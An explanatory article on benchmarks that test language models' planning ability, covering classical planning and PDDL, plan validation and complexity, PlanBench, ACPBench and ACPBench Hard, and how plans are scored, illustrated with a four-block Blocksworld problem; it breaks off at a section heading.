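# Benchmarks for planning ability in language models: how they work and what they can show

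## What a planning problem is and how a plan is checked

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out in advance a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. A planning benchmark gives this task to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model receives a description of the starting situation, the permitted actions and the goal, and writes a plan. A second program checks the plan against fixed rules or carries it out in a simulation. Tasks include stacking coloured blocks, arranging a trip within a budget and doing chores in a simulated house.

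Much of the vocabulary and many of the tools used in these benchmarks come from automated planning, a branch of AI that dates from the 1960s. Its researchers build general-purpose planning software, and they had spent decades defining problems, checking solutions and comparing programs before anyone tested language models on the same problems.

### States, actions and goals

The basic form goes by the name of classical planning. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper urging researchers on language models to adopt the older field's standards, define a classical planning problem by six components:

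- a finite set of states *S*
- a known initial state *s*₀
- a set of goal states within *S*
- a set of actions *A*, of which only some apply in any given state
- a transition function *f*, which gives the single state *f*(*a*, *s*) that results from taking action *a* in state *s*
- a cost for each action, never below zero

A plan is a sequence of actions in which the first action applies in *s*₀, each later action applies in the state the previous one produced, and the last action produces a goal state.

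In practice, people describe a state by the facts that hold in it, so they don't have to list the states one by one. They describe an action by its preconditions (facts that must hold before the action) and its effects. Add effects are facts the action makes true, and delete effects are facts it makes false. If all the preconditions of *a* hold in *s*, the next state is (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), which removes the deleted facts from *s*, puts in the added ones, and leaves everything else as it was.

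A small example from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a test suite for language models, illustrates the parts of a planning problem. At the start, a red block is on a blue block and a yellow block is on an orange block, with the blue and orange blocks on the table. A hand can hold one block at a time, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. Any state with orange on red is a goal state, wherever the other blocks are. There are four actions: *pick-up* lifts a block from the table, *put-down* places a held block on the table, *unstack* lifts a block off another block, and *stack* places a held block on another block.

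Researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *Unstack* looks like this:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?upper ?lower)
  :precondition (and (on ?upper ?lower) (clear ?upper) (handempty))
  :effect (and (not (on ?upper ?lower))
               (not (clear ?upper))
               (not (handempty))
               (clear ?lower)
               (holding ?upper)))
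```

The names with question marks are variables. Replacing `?upper` with yellow and `?lower` with orange gives one particular action. It requires that yellow is on orange, nothing is on top of yellow ("clear") and the hand is empty. The lines with `not` are the delete effects. PDDL separates the domain, which defines the kinds of objects and actions (here the four moves of Blocksworld), from the instance, which gives particular objects, an initial state and a goal. One domain can therefore have any number of instances.

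PlanBench supplies a reference plan of four actions for this instance. The table follows the state through it.

| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | red on blue, yellow on orange, blue and orange on table; red and yellow clear; hand empty |
| unstack yellow from orange | yellow on orange, yellow clear, hand empty | red on blue, blue and orange on table; red and orange clear; hand holds yellow |
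| put down yellow | hand holds yellow | red on blue, blue, orange and yellow on table; red, orange and yellow clear; hand empty |
| pick up orange | orange on table, orange clear, hand empty | red on blue, blue and yellow on table; red and yellow clear; hand holds orange |
| stack orange on red | hand holds orange, red clear | orange on red, red on blue, blue and yellow on table; orange and yellow clear; hand empty |

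Each row's preconditions appear in the state of the row above, and the last state contains the goal.

This bookkeeping works only under strong assumptions. The planner knows the initial state completely, every action has exactly one outcome, and nothing is hidden. Actions take no time, and the goal concerns only the final state. Named variants of planning drop these assumptions one at a time. In conformant planning, the initial state is uncertain. For example, the planner may not know which block is under the yellow one. Non-deterministic planning allows an action to have several outcomes, as when a hand sometimes drops its block, and probabilistic planning assigns probabilities to those outcomes. A fixed sequence of actions then often fails, so the solution is usually a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. Temporal planning gives actions durations, and numeric planning lets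 them change quantities such as fuel or money.

### What a planner does

A classical planner is a program that takes a domain and an instance in formal notation and looks for a plan. The most popular method is heuristic search. The program starts at the initial state, works out which states the applicable actions lead to, and continues from whichever seems closest to the goal. It estimates closeness with a heuristic, a quick calculation based on the problem description. One common heuristic ignores all delete effects. In the four-block problem, only two first moves are possible, lifting yellow or lifting red. With delete effects ignored, the goal is three actions away after lifting yellow and four away after lifting red, so the search tries yellow first. Fast Downward, which Katz and colleagues call the most popular planning system, offers many such heuristics and search methods.

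In satisficing planning, any valid plan succeeds, while in optimal planning only a plan with the lowest total cost does. Valmeekam and colleagues gave the four-block problem to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and it replied with six actions. After putting yellow aside, it also took red off blue and set it on the table, then placed orange on red. Moving red was unnecessary but broke no rule, so the plan passes as a satisficing answer. If each action has a cost of one, the plan fails as an optimal answer, because the other four actions are enough. No plan can be shorter than that, since the hand must lift yellow and let go of it before it can lift orange and set it on red.

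An optimal planner must guarantee that no other plan has a lower cost than the one it returns. The best-known algorithm that can do this, A\*, explores states in order of the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, A\* returns a plan with the lowest possible cost. This guarantee takes a lot of computation because most of the effort goes into ruling out better plans, so A\* is a poor choice when any plan would do.

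A sound planner returns only valid plans, and a complete planner finds a plan whenever one exists. The 1971 planning algorithm STRIPS was sound but incomplete, so users could trust its plans, but it missed some that existed. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that a language model guarantees neither property. They discard every plan that fails an automatic check, which makes the model and the check together sound, but still not complete.

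### Why checking is cheap and finding is hard

A program called a validator performs this check. It starts from the initial state, tests the first action's preconditions, applies its effects, and then does the same for each later action, as in the table above. A plan fails if an action's preconditions are not met or if the final state does not satisfy the goal. Without its second action, *put down yellow*, the four-block plan fails at *pick up orange* because the hand is full. If only the last action is removed, the remaining actions all run, but the goal is not met because the hand is still holding orange.

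Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe VAL, the standard validator. They first built it for a planning competition that produced several thousand plans, too many to check by hand. It also settled disputes over what PDDL means, since two planners can implement different interpretations of the language and each be correct under its own. A validator deserves more trust than a planner mainly because it is a simpler program and easier to inspect, as *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) argues. That paper also supplies a validator for plans whose actions have durations, with a machine-checked proof that the program follows the language's formal definition.

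Validation takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The validator only has to follow one path, while a planner has to find it among a number of states that grows exponentially with the number of facts. If each of *n* facts can be true or false, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. Many are impossible (a block cannot be on the table and in the hand), but the number of possible states still grows quickly. Four blocks and a hand can be in 125 different states, and ten blocks and a hand in about 105 million.

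*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) shows that even deciding whether a plan exists is, in general, PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class.

Planning needs little memory. To decide whether some plan of at most *N* actions leads from state *X* to state *Y*, a computer can try every state as a halfway point and ask the same question about each half, with *N*/2 actions allowed. The halving goes only about log₂ *N* levels deep, and the computer has to remember just a few states at each level. A plan never needs to visit the same state twice, so *N* need not exceed 2ⁿ, and the depth is at most about *n*. The running time, however, is enormous. Conversely, Bylander showed how to rewrite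 any computation that uses polynomial memory as a planning problem, with one action for each step the machine could take at each place in its memory. A fast method for all planning problems would therefore be a fast method for everything in PSPACE, and few theorists expect such a method to exist.

The same complexity result holds even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects. For actions with one of each, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) still treat the exact difficulty as unknown in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*. Dropping the classical assumptions makes planning harder. Helmert and Röger's lecture notes, *Planning and Optimization B7. Computational Complexity of Planning* (2025), list partially observable planning with non-deterministic actions as complete for doubly exponential time, and most forms of numeric planning as undecidable, which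 means that no program can answer every case.

These results describe the worst case over all domains, and a particular domain can be far easier. Blocksworld is, if any valid plan will do. Checking a plan can also be difficult. The shortest plan for a problem may be exponentially long, which makes it impractical even to write down. A validator also confirms only that a plan works. Confirming that no other plan has a lower cost is again PSPACE-complete, so researchers use a trusted optimal planner to find the lowest cost. *ProtoReasoning* (2025), a study that trains language models on planning and other problems, accepts any plan that passes VAL when the task is to find a valid plan. When the task is to find a lowest-cost plan, it uses Fast Downward to compute a reference cost.

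### The International Planning Competition

Worst-case theorems give little guidance on which planner to use, so researchers turn to the International Planning Competition, held every few years since 1998. PDDL began as the competition's common language. Planners had previously used different notations. Howe, Knoblock and colleagues (1998) wrote in the language's manual, *Pddl*, that they hoped to encourage standard problem sets that anyone could use to compare planners.

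The organisers run all the planners on the same hardware. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) reports 65 entries from 23 teams in the classical track, which had separate contests for optimal planning, satisficing planning and speed. Each planner had 8 GiB of memory and 30 minutes per problem, or five minutes in the speed contest. The seven domains were new to the track and included a Rubik's Cube, a board game with a shifting maze, and fitting quantum circuits to real hardware.

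New domains matter because the competition is meant to reward general methods. A team that knew the domains beforehand could build in a shortcut for each, and its score would reflect that knowledge. This has happened. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026), which collected 29 past entrants and reran them on modern computers, left out one family of planners because the source code of its 2008 entry relied on knowledge of specific domains. Among the planners it kept, coverage (the number of instances for which a planner finds a valid plan) rose from 537 for the best entrant of 2000 to 953 for the best of 2023, on the same 42 domains. Still, Taitler and colleagues warn that no year's selection of domains represents every possible task, and that this biases the overall scores.

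### Why the problems suit language models

One of the two main reasons people use planning problems to test language models is that a program can check the answers. Judging an essay or a piece of advice takes a human reader or another model, and either may be wrong. A validator can check a plan without relying on anyone's opinion or a reference answer, so GPT-4's six-action plan counts as correct even though it differs from the reference plan.

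PDDL also gives testers a supply of new problems. Generator programs for more than 50 PDDL domains produce random instances with as many objects as the tester chooses. New instances reduce the risk of contamination, which occurs when test problems or their solutions are in a model's training data. Testers can also make the problems harder as models improve. The Blocksworld instances in PlanBench have at most five blocks and can each be solved in 16 actions or fewer. Corrêa and colleagues generated new instances with up to 477 blocks, some of which require plans of more than 1,000 actions.

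## PlanBench and ACPBench, test suites generated from formal domains

PlanBench translates PDDL problems into English for a language model, translates the model's answer back into PDDL and checks it with a validator. ACPBench, a later suite, also starts from PDDL. Its questions cover individual reasoning steps in planning, such as which actions are possible in a given state, so a model can answer them without writing a plan.

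### From a PDDL file to a marked answer

Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench in two parts. The first is shared by all domains and contains a planner (Fast Downward), a validator (VAL) and the code that assembles the prompts. The second, which anyone adding a domain has to supply, consists of the PDDL domain file, a random instance generator and a translator between PDDL and English.

For a Blocksworld question, the generator produces an instance and the planner finds a reference plan for it. The translator has a fixed English template for each kind of fact and each action, so `(on red blue)` becomes "the red block is on top of the blue block". It joins these phrases into a stiff but complete description of the initial state and the goal.

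The prompt first describes the domain's actions, with their preconditions and effects, in English. It then gives one solved example and a new instance for which the model has to write a plan. In the example given with the previous section's four-block problem, the blue block starts on the orange one and the goal is to have orange on blue. The example's plan (unstack, put down, pick up, stack) has the same four actions in the same order as the reference plan for the four-block problem. GPT-4 could have copied the pattern and changed the colours, but it wrote six actions.

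The example also shows the model the expected format, with one action per line and a marker at the end. A program extracts the plan and matches each line to an action template, or takes the verb as the action and the nouns as its objects. VAL then runs the result. If the program cannot extract a plan, the answer counts as wrong. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) used a smaller version of the suite and excluded unreadable answers, which favours a model that often breaks the format. Extraction became harder with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1-preview did not always keep to the format, so *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) used a second language model to rewrite the answers as PDDL before checking them. The second model could in principle repair or spoil a plan while rewriting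 it.

### PlanBench's eight test cases

Only two of the eight test cases, plan generation and cost-optimal planning, require planning in the full sense. The other six test individual abilities used in planning. The table gives the first published results, all on Blocksworld, for GPT-4 and for InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. Goal reformulation has three variants.

| Test case | What the model has to do | GPT-4 | InstructGPT |
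|---|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | Write any valid plan | 34.3% | 6.8% |
| Cost-optimal planning | Write a plan with the lowest cost | 33% | 5.8% |
| Plan verification | Judge a given plan and name the fault, if there is one | 58.6% | 12% |
| Predicting execution | Give the state after a given sequence of actions | 31.8% | 0.6% |
| Plan reuse | Solve a problem for which the first part of the example's plan is enough | 65.3% | 17% |
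| Replanning | Write a new plan after an unexpected change | 48.1% | 6.6% |
| Generalisation | Apply the procedure behind the example's plan to a new problem | 28.2% | 9.8% |
| Goal reformulation, reordered | Solve the example again with its goal facts in another order | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Goal reformulation, full to partial | Solve it again with some goal facts left out | 87% | 77.8% |
| Goal reformulation, partial to full | Solve it again with goal facts added | 58% | 60.5% |

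For cost-optimal planning, the prompt states how many minutes each action takes. In Blocksworld, every action takes one minute. In Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, loading takes one minute, driving two and flying five. The solved example in the published Logistics prompt wrongly gives a total of four minutes for a plan with two flights, one loading and one unloading, which should take 12. This error doesn't affect the scores in the table, which come from Blocksworld.

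Plan verification tests whether a model can check a plan without having to search for one. The prompt shows three examples: a plan that works, a plan that runs but misses the goal, and a plan with an impossible action. The model must then say whether a new plan is valid. If it isn't, the model must name either the first impossible action and a precondition that fails, or a goal fact that is missing at the end. The test of predicting execution uses only action sequences that can run, so the model only has to track how the state changes, as in the state table of the previous section.

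Goal reformulation tests whether a model recognises a problem it has just been given when the problem reappears in a slightly different form. Plan reuse is a little harder, because the model has to identify where it can stop. For replanning, the software runs the first part of a plan until the hand holds a block, then puts that block on top of some other clear block and reports the change. The old plan no longer works, so the model has to plan from the new state. In the generalisation test, a fixed program with loops or conditions generates the example plans, for instance by adding one clear block after another to a stack. The model should infer the procedure and apply it to a different number of blocks.

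The main data set has 600 Blocksworld instances, with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps, and 285 Logistics instances. The generalisation test uses another 500 Blocksworld instances. PlanBench has about 26,250 prompts across all test cases, including obfuscated versions that replace the names of things and actions with misleading or random words. Valmeekam and colleagues later added Depots, a domain that involves stacking crates and moving them by truck, to every test case except generalisation.

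### What the first scores suggested

GPT-4 and InstructGPT scored highest on problems where the prompt already contained the answer. These problems change only the order of the goal facts in a solved example, so the model can copy the example's plan. InstructGPT did as well as GPT-4 on them, although it failed at almost everything else in the suite. GPT-4 still failed on 139 of the 600.

The low score for predicting execution is harder to reconcile with planning. Following a given sequence needs no search, so a system that planned by working out the result of each action should find this easier than planning, but GPT-4 did slightly worse at it. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was more likely matching patterns than reasoning, though they based this mainly on its collapse on the obfuscated problems. Differences in scoring weaken the comparison between tasks. One wrong fact in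 the predicted state makes the answer wrong, while a plan can contain unnecessary steps and still pass.

They also regraded GPT-4's plans under looser rules. In the loosest version, VAL ignored both preconditions and delete effects, so a plan passed if its actions added every goal fact that was missing at the start. Many plans still failed because they lacked an action that the goal required, so wrong ordering alone can't explain those failures.

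Newer models solve nearly all of the basic Blocksworld test. On the leaderboard in the team's code repository, *LLMs and Planning*, o1-preview solves 97.8% of the 600 instances and DeepSeek R1 solves 99.1%. On other parts of PlanBench, recent results vary widely between models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran models without tools three times on 50 problems per set. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 99% of the Depots problems and 97% of the Logistics problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 21% of Depots and 49% of Logistics.

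Across four PlanBench sets, two of them obfuscated, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28%, far below the 77% of GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model from the same company. This suggests that something in the set-up lowered GPT-5.4's score, so the result is weak evidence of a gap in planning ability. The marking may also have contributed. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether each plan corresponded to the reference plan, and such a judge can reject a valid plan that differs from the reference.

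PlanBench includes a generator as well as a fixed set of problems, so researchers can still make new problems with it. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) uses 112 new replanning cases with five or six blocks, filtered to exclude any with the same structure as one of 2,207 published problems. Other researchers have turned to harder problems from outside the suite. For example, in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested GPT-5 and two other models on domains from the International Planning Competition.

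### Adding domains

PlanBench covers few domains partly because someone has to write the English templates for each one. *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning* (2023) introduces AutoPlanBench, which uses a language model to write the templates. On PlanBench's problems, models scored about the same with the automatic prompts as with the handmade ones. According to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), AutoPlanBench has ten new domains with 21 problems each.

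Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench*, also tried automatic templates but found that they needed heavy correction, so five researchers wrote the English for 13 domains by hand. Eleven are standard planning domains. Another, Alfworld, describes household tasks. The team invented the last one, in which people swap objects, for the benchmark.

### ACPBench's seven questions

The "ACP" in ACPBench stands for action, change and planning. Kokel and colleagues reasoned that an agent may reach a goal without being able to plan, so they picked seven types of reasoning that reliable planning depends on and wrote yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about each. The table illustrates the seven types with the four-block problem, in which the red block starts on the blue one, the yellow block starts on the orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one.

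| Type | Example question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Can the hand pick up the orange block now? | No, yellow is on it |
| Progression | Will orange be clear after the hand lifts yellow off it? | Yes |
| Reachability | Can the hand ever hold red and yellow together? | No |
| Action reachability | Can "stack red on red" ever become possible? | No |
| Validation | Is "unstack yellow, pick up orange, stack orange on red" a plan? | No, the hand is full at the second action |
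| Justification | Can GPT-4's six-action plan do without the two actions that move red? | Yes |
| Landmarks | Does the hand have to hold orange at some point in every plan? | Yes |

Some of these questions, such as whether a fact is reachable, are as hard in general as planning itself. ACPBench therefore includes only questions whose answers can be proved. For a "yes" on reachability, it runs some actions and takes a fact from the resulting state. For a "no", it uses one of a few simple proofs. One is that the fact would stay out of reach even if actions never made anything false, which means it is also out of reach under the real rules. Another is that two facts exclude each other, like the two held blocks in the table. A third is that the fact is false and of a kind that no action can change. The answers are certain, but cases with short proofs are overrepresented.

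To collect states, the generator takes 25 problem files per domain, uses classical planners to produce up to 1,000 plans for each, and follows those plans, along with random actions that branch off from them. The test set keeps ten examples per domain for each type.

Kokel and colleagues tested 22 language models, giving each two solved examples and asking it to reason step by step. Guessing would score 50% on the yes-or-no questions and 25% on multiple choice, and many small models scored close to that. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, averaged 82% on yes-or-no questions and 75% on multiple choice, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B averaged 80% and 77%. Validation and action reachability were the hardest question types. GPT-4o scored only 57.5% on yes-or-no questions about action reachability.

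The o1 models, tested separately, did better than the other models on multiple-choice questions, where o1-preview averaged 87%. Kokel and colleagues reported no notable progress on yes-or-no questions. This is true when o1 is compared with the best other model for each type of question, but o1-preview's average of 90% was well above GPT-4o's. The o1 runs cost about 20 times as much.

Scores vary a good deal between domains, which averages can hide. *ProRAC* (2025), which uses ACPBench's multiple-choice questions to test a state-tracking method, reports that GPT-4o without the method scored 100% on validation questions in the object-swapping domain and 30% in Rovers, where vehicles collect samples and images.

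### Open answers in ACPBench Hard

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the seven types as open questions, because a planner has no list of four options to choose from and must itself produce every possible action in a state. It also adds an eighth type, which asks for an action that brings the goal one step closer. There are 1,040 questions, ten for each type in each of the 13 domains.

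In the four-block problem, a correct answer to the open applicability question must list both applicable actions, unstacking yellow from orange and unstacking red from blue. An answer that omits one or adds another is wrong. For the open reachability question, the model must name a fact that can never become true, or answer "None" if every fact can.

Because such questions can have many correct answers, some of the marking needs a classical planner. If a model names a fact that is not on the stored list of unreachable ones, the marking program makes that fact the goal and runs a planner. If the planner finds a plan, the fact was reachable and the answer is wrong. For landmarks, the program looks for a plan that avoids the proposed fact. If the model answers "the hand holds orange", the program adds a new fact, "the hand has never held orange", which is true at the start. Every action that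 puts orange in the hand makes this fact false, and the goal requires it to be true at the end. No plan can satisfy this goal, so holding orange is a landmark. For the next-action question, an optimal planner compares the length of the shortest remaining plan before and after the proposed action. Marking these answers can be as hard as planning, unlike checking a finished plan.

The change of format lowered most scores sharply. The table compares multiple-choice results from ACPBench with open answers from ACPBench Hard.

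| Type | GPT-4o, choice | GPT-4o, open | o1-preview, choice | o1-preview, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | 89% | 25% | 95% | 44% |
| Progression | 90% | 78% | 96% | 89% |
| Reachability | 77% | 32% | 86% | 66% |
| Action reachability | 53% | 1% | 85% | 12% |
| Validation | 54% | 62% | 63% | 26% |
| Justification | 81% | 54% | 89% | 46% |
| Landmarks | 79% | 29% | 96% | 56% |
| Next action | – | 55% | – | 80% |

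Some of these scores depend more on how answers are marked than on how well the model reasons. The open validation question asks for the position of the first impossible action, and 86% of o1-preview's wrong answers were off by exactly one. It may often have found the right action and miscounted. In action reachability, the marking can instead overstate the model's reasoning, since nine of its 16 correct answers were "None".

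The experiments also limited most answers to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). o1-preview used an average of 5,705 tokens on the multiple-choice questions, where it had no such limit. DeepSeek R1 scored 5% on open applicability, against 21% for DeepSeek V3, the company's ordinary language model, but the limit may have cut off R1's reasoning. These results are therefore weak evidence of what reasoning models can do with enough tokens.

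Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, report newer scores on the open questions, but only for freely downloadable models. Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning mode on, scored 93% on validation and 76% on progression, but 39% on applicability and 7% on action reachability. They also confirm that question format affects scores. On action reachability, the models averaged 63% on yes-or-no questions and 3% on open ones.

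*AwarenessBench* (2026) turns PlanBench's plan-generation problems into 1,805 multiple-choice questions, in which the model picks the valid plan from among flawed ones. This format makes marking simple and lets the designers use typical errors as wrong options. However, the model only has to recognise a valid plan rather than find one, so a high score does not show that it could do PlanBench's original task.

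ActionReasoningBench, another suite built on formal domains, tests models on the effects of action sequences. Some questions involve numbers or combine several skills. A language model marks the open-ended answers, a method Kokel and colleagues consider less reliable than marking with their own programs.

### Do component scores predict whole plans?

A failed plan on PlanBench does not show whether the model misread the state, forgot an effect or chose a bad route. Component questions can separate these errors, but they are a useful guide to planning only if a model that does better on them also writes better plans.

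Kokel and colleagues tried to test this directly. They trained Granite 8B, a small IBM model, on ACPBench questions from eight domains. Its average multiple-choice score rose from about 20% to 93% in those domains, and from 17% to 71% in five domains absent from the training. They then gave it PlanBench's plan-generation problems. Its score rose from 24 to 44 on Blocksworld and from 14 to 15 on Logistics, although the training had covered both domains. It is unclear from the published table whether these figures are percentages or numbers of solved problems. If they are numbers of solved problems, the Blocksworld gain is only about three percentage points. Either way, the model came close to mastering the component skills, but its plan generation improved only to a limited extent on Blocksworld and hardly at all on Logistics.

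o1-preview shows the opposite mismatch. It solved nearly all of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems but listed the possible actions correctly in only 44% of ACPBench Hard's questions. The domains and token limits differ, so this is not a clean comparison, but such a gap would be expected anyway, because a model writing a plan needs only one suitable action at each step, not a complete list. It can also take a detour and still reach the goal. A search program that relied on the model for its list of actions would miss plans whenever the list was incomplete.

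Component scores may not even measure a single ability. Huang and colleagues analysed the ACPBench Hard answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. With one ability θ and one difficulty *b*, the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − *b*), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Their preferred model has two abilities and multiplies the chances:

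P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

Under this formula, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. Progression, validation and applicability depend mainly on the first ability, which Huang and colleagues interpret as working out single steps. Reachability, action reachability and landmarks depend mainly on the second, which they interpret as considering all the states that could arise. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second.

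The statistical advantage of two abilities over one is modest. The two-ability model correctly predicted 86.1% of the answers held back from fitting, compared with 84.7% for the one-ability model. Two standard measures that penalise extra complexity also favoured the two-ability model. An experiment supports the interpretation more directly. When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B complete lists of what was reachable, its reachability score rose from 57% to 70%. When it had to write a program to produce the list, the score fell to 35%, mostly because its programs described the problem or listed the states incorrectly.

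It is less certain that the second ability stays about the same in stronger models. Huang and colleagues tested no model with more than 27 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and no proprietary systems. In the older ACPBench Hard results, o1-preview scored about twice as high as GPT-4o on both reachability and landmarks.

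## How a plan is scored

GPT-4's six-action answer to the four-block problem puts the orange block on the red one, but two of its actions are unnecessary. It counts as a success on one measure, two-thirds of a success on another and a failure on a third. A plan's score depends on the measure a benchmark uses and on who or what judges the answers.

### Scoring a single plan

A plan is executable if all its actions can run, and valid if it also reaches the goal.

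*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024) reports both measures. A single wrong action can make a plan invalid, so a model can improve considerably before its validity rate rises. If a model gets each action right 99% of the time, its chance of getting 100 in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.5%, the chance is about 61%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any error makes the plan invalid, but real models often take harmless detours, as GPT-4 did with red.

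An executable plan may still achieve nothing. In the four-block problem, the hand can lift the yellow block, put it down, and then repeat both actions. All four actions can run, but the orange block never moves. Huang and colleagues count only plans with more than three actions, to exclude empty ones, but this plan would pass that filter.

They also give partial credit, which they use as a reward in training. A valid plan earns 1. An invalid plan's score is the length of the longest unbroken run of actions it shares with a reference plan, divided by the length of the reference plan.

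The International Planning Competition measures quality differently. For satisficing planning, Katz and colleagues give its score for each solved problem as *c\**/*c*, where *c* is the plan's cost and *c\** is the lowest cost of any known plan. An unsolved problem scores 0. If each action costs one, GPT-4's plan scores 4/6, or 0.67. The table applies all these measures to five plans for the four-block problem.

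| Plan | Executable | Valid | Partial credit | Competition score | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference plan (four actions) | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| GPT-4's plan (six actions) | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.67 | No |
| GPT-4's plan without its last action | Yes | No | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| Reference plan without *put down yellow* | No | No | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| Lifting yellow and putting it down, twice | Yes | No | 0.5 | 0 | No |

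The three failed plans get the same partial credit, although GPT-4's shortened plan is one action away from the goal and the shortened reference plan breaks a rule at its second action. If plans were scored only on overlap with the reference plan, GPT-4's valid plan would also get 0.5. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suggest comparing each plan with several reference plans. PlanBench gives no partial credit, though Valmeekam and colleagues mention it as a possible improvement. Tests in simulated homes often give credit for the share of goal conditions met.

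The choice between validity and executability can reverse a ranking. Huang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on eight domains and tested them on two others. One version had learned to write out the preconditions and effects of each action. All its plans for the new domains were executable, which suggests that it had learned to follow the rules of an unfamiliar domain, but none reached the goal. Another version, trained further with the partial-credit reward, wrote executable plans for only 23% of the problems but solved 12.5%.

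### Scoring a set of problems

Coverage, the share of problems solved with a valid plan, is the most common overall score. It depends on how many problems each domain contributes. A model that solved 90% of PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems and 20% of its 285 Logistics problems would have 67% coverage over the whole set, but would average 55% if both domains counted equally. For this reason, later planning competitions used more uniform numbers of problems per domain.

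Coverage also doesn't account for plan cost. Suppose one system solves eight of ten problems, each at twice the best known cost, and another solves six, all at the best known cost. The first system has higher coverage, 80% to 60%, but a lower competition score, 4 points to 6.

The competition score is relative because *c\** depends on which plans are available. If nobody had found a four-action plan for the four-block problem, GPT-4's six actions would have scored 1. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both use the same reference costs.

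### Why a lucky optimal plan is not a guarantee

To confirm that the four-action plan is optimal, a program has to rule out every shorter plan. Within three actions, 13 states can be reached, including the start, and none of them has orange on red. This check is quick, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the plan.

In Blocksworld, finding a cheapest plan can be much harder than finding a valid one. Katz and colleagues describe a recipe that solves any Blocksworld problem without search: put every block on the table, then build the required stacks from the bottom up. For the four-block problem, this recipe gives the same six actions as GPT-4's plan. GPT-4 may not have followed the recipe, but a valid plan here is not evidence of search. Finding a cheapest plan in Blocksworld is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

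On PlanBench's small Blocksworld problems, GPT-4 scored only about one percentage point lower on the stricter test, in which the prompt asked for an optimal plan.

In the competition's optimal track, the organisers disqualify a planner that returns a plan whose cost is not the lowest possible. Katz and colleagues consider it meaningless to count how often a planner without a guarantee of optimality happens to find an optimal plan, because optimality is hard to check and anyone who relies on it has to trust the planner's guarantee. When a planner with that guarantee returns a plan of cost four, its users learn that no lower-cost plan exists, whereas the same plan from a language model shows them only that a cost of four is possible.

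This objection is right about guarantees but too strict for benchmarks. When the testers know the lowest cost, the share of optimal plans is a reasonable measure of plan quality. The average of *c\**/*c* is usually more informative, because a plan one action too long scores only slightly lower.

### Extracting the plan from the answer

A program has to extract the plan from the model's text before checking it, and extraction errors can change the result. One of PlanBench's extraction methods takes the verb in a line as the action and the nouns as its objects. This method could swap the two blocks in a sentence such as "from the orange block, unstack the yellow one", causing a correct plan to fail.

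Errors can also help the model. If the program skips a line it can't read, it may remove an illegal action and leave a valid plan. Katz and colleagues report a related fault in code written for a single task, which may not check that the problem allows every action in a plan. They therefore recommend a separate validator.

How testers treat unreadable answers can change a score substantially. Suppose 60 of 100 answers contain a valid plan, 20 contain an invalid one and 20 are unreadable. The score is 60% if testers count the unreadable answers as wrong and 75% if they leave them out. Counting them as wrong is fairer when the prompt states the format clearly, but the score then partly measures whether the model follows instructions. Reporting the number of unreadable answers separately would show how much of a low score comes from formatting.

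### Validators, labelled answers and model judges

Once the plan is in a usable form, there are three common ways to judge it. The first is to use a validator, which runs the plan on a formal model of the problem and accepts any plan that works. Someone has to write the model first, which is easy for Blocksworld and much harder for a task stated in everyday language.

Many benchmarks instead compare the answer with a labelled solution. This takes little work and gives the same result every time, but it is fair only if the problem has a single correct answer. This method would mark GPT-4's six-action plan as wrong.

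A third option is to have another language model judge the plan. A model judge can read any format and ignore differences in wording, but it has to check the plan itself and may make mistakes. GPT-4 failed about four in ten of PlanBench's verification problems. Huang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2-7B to flag wrong steps. These models found nearly all the wrong steps, but about one in ten of the steps they flagged was correct. Katz and colleagues call model judges unreliable for planning and recommend validators wherever possible.

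### Plain models and models with a planner

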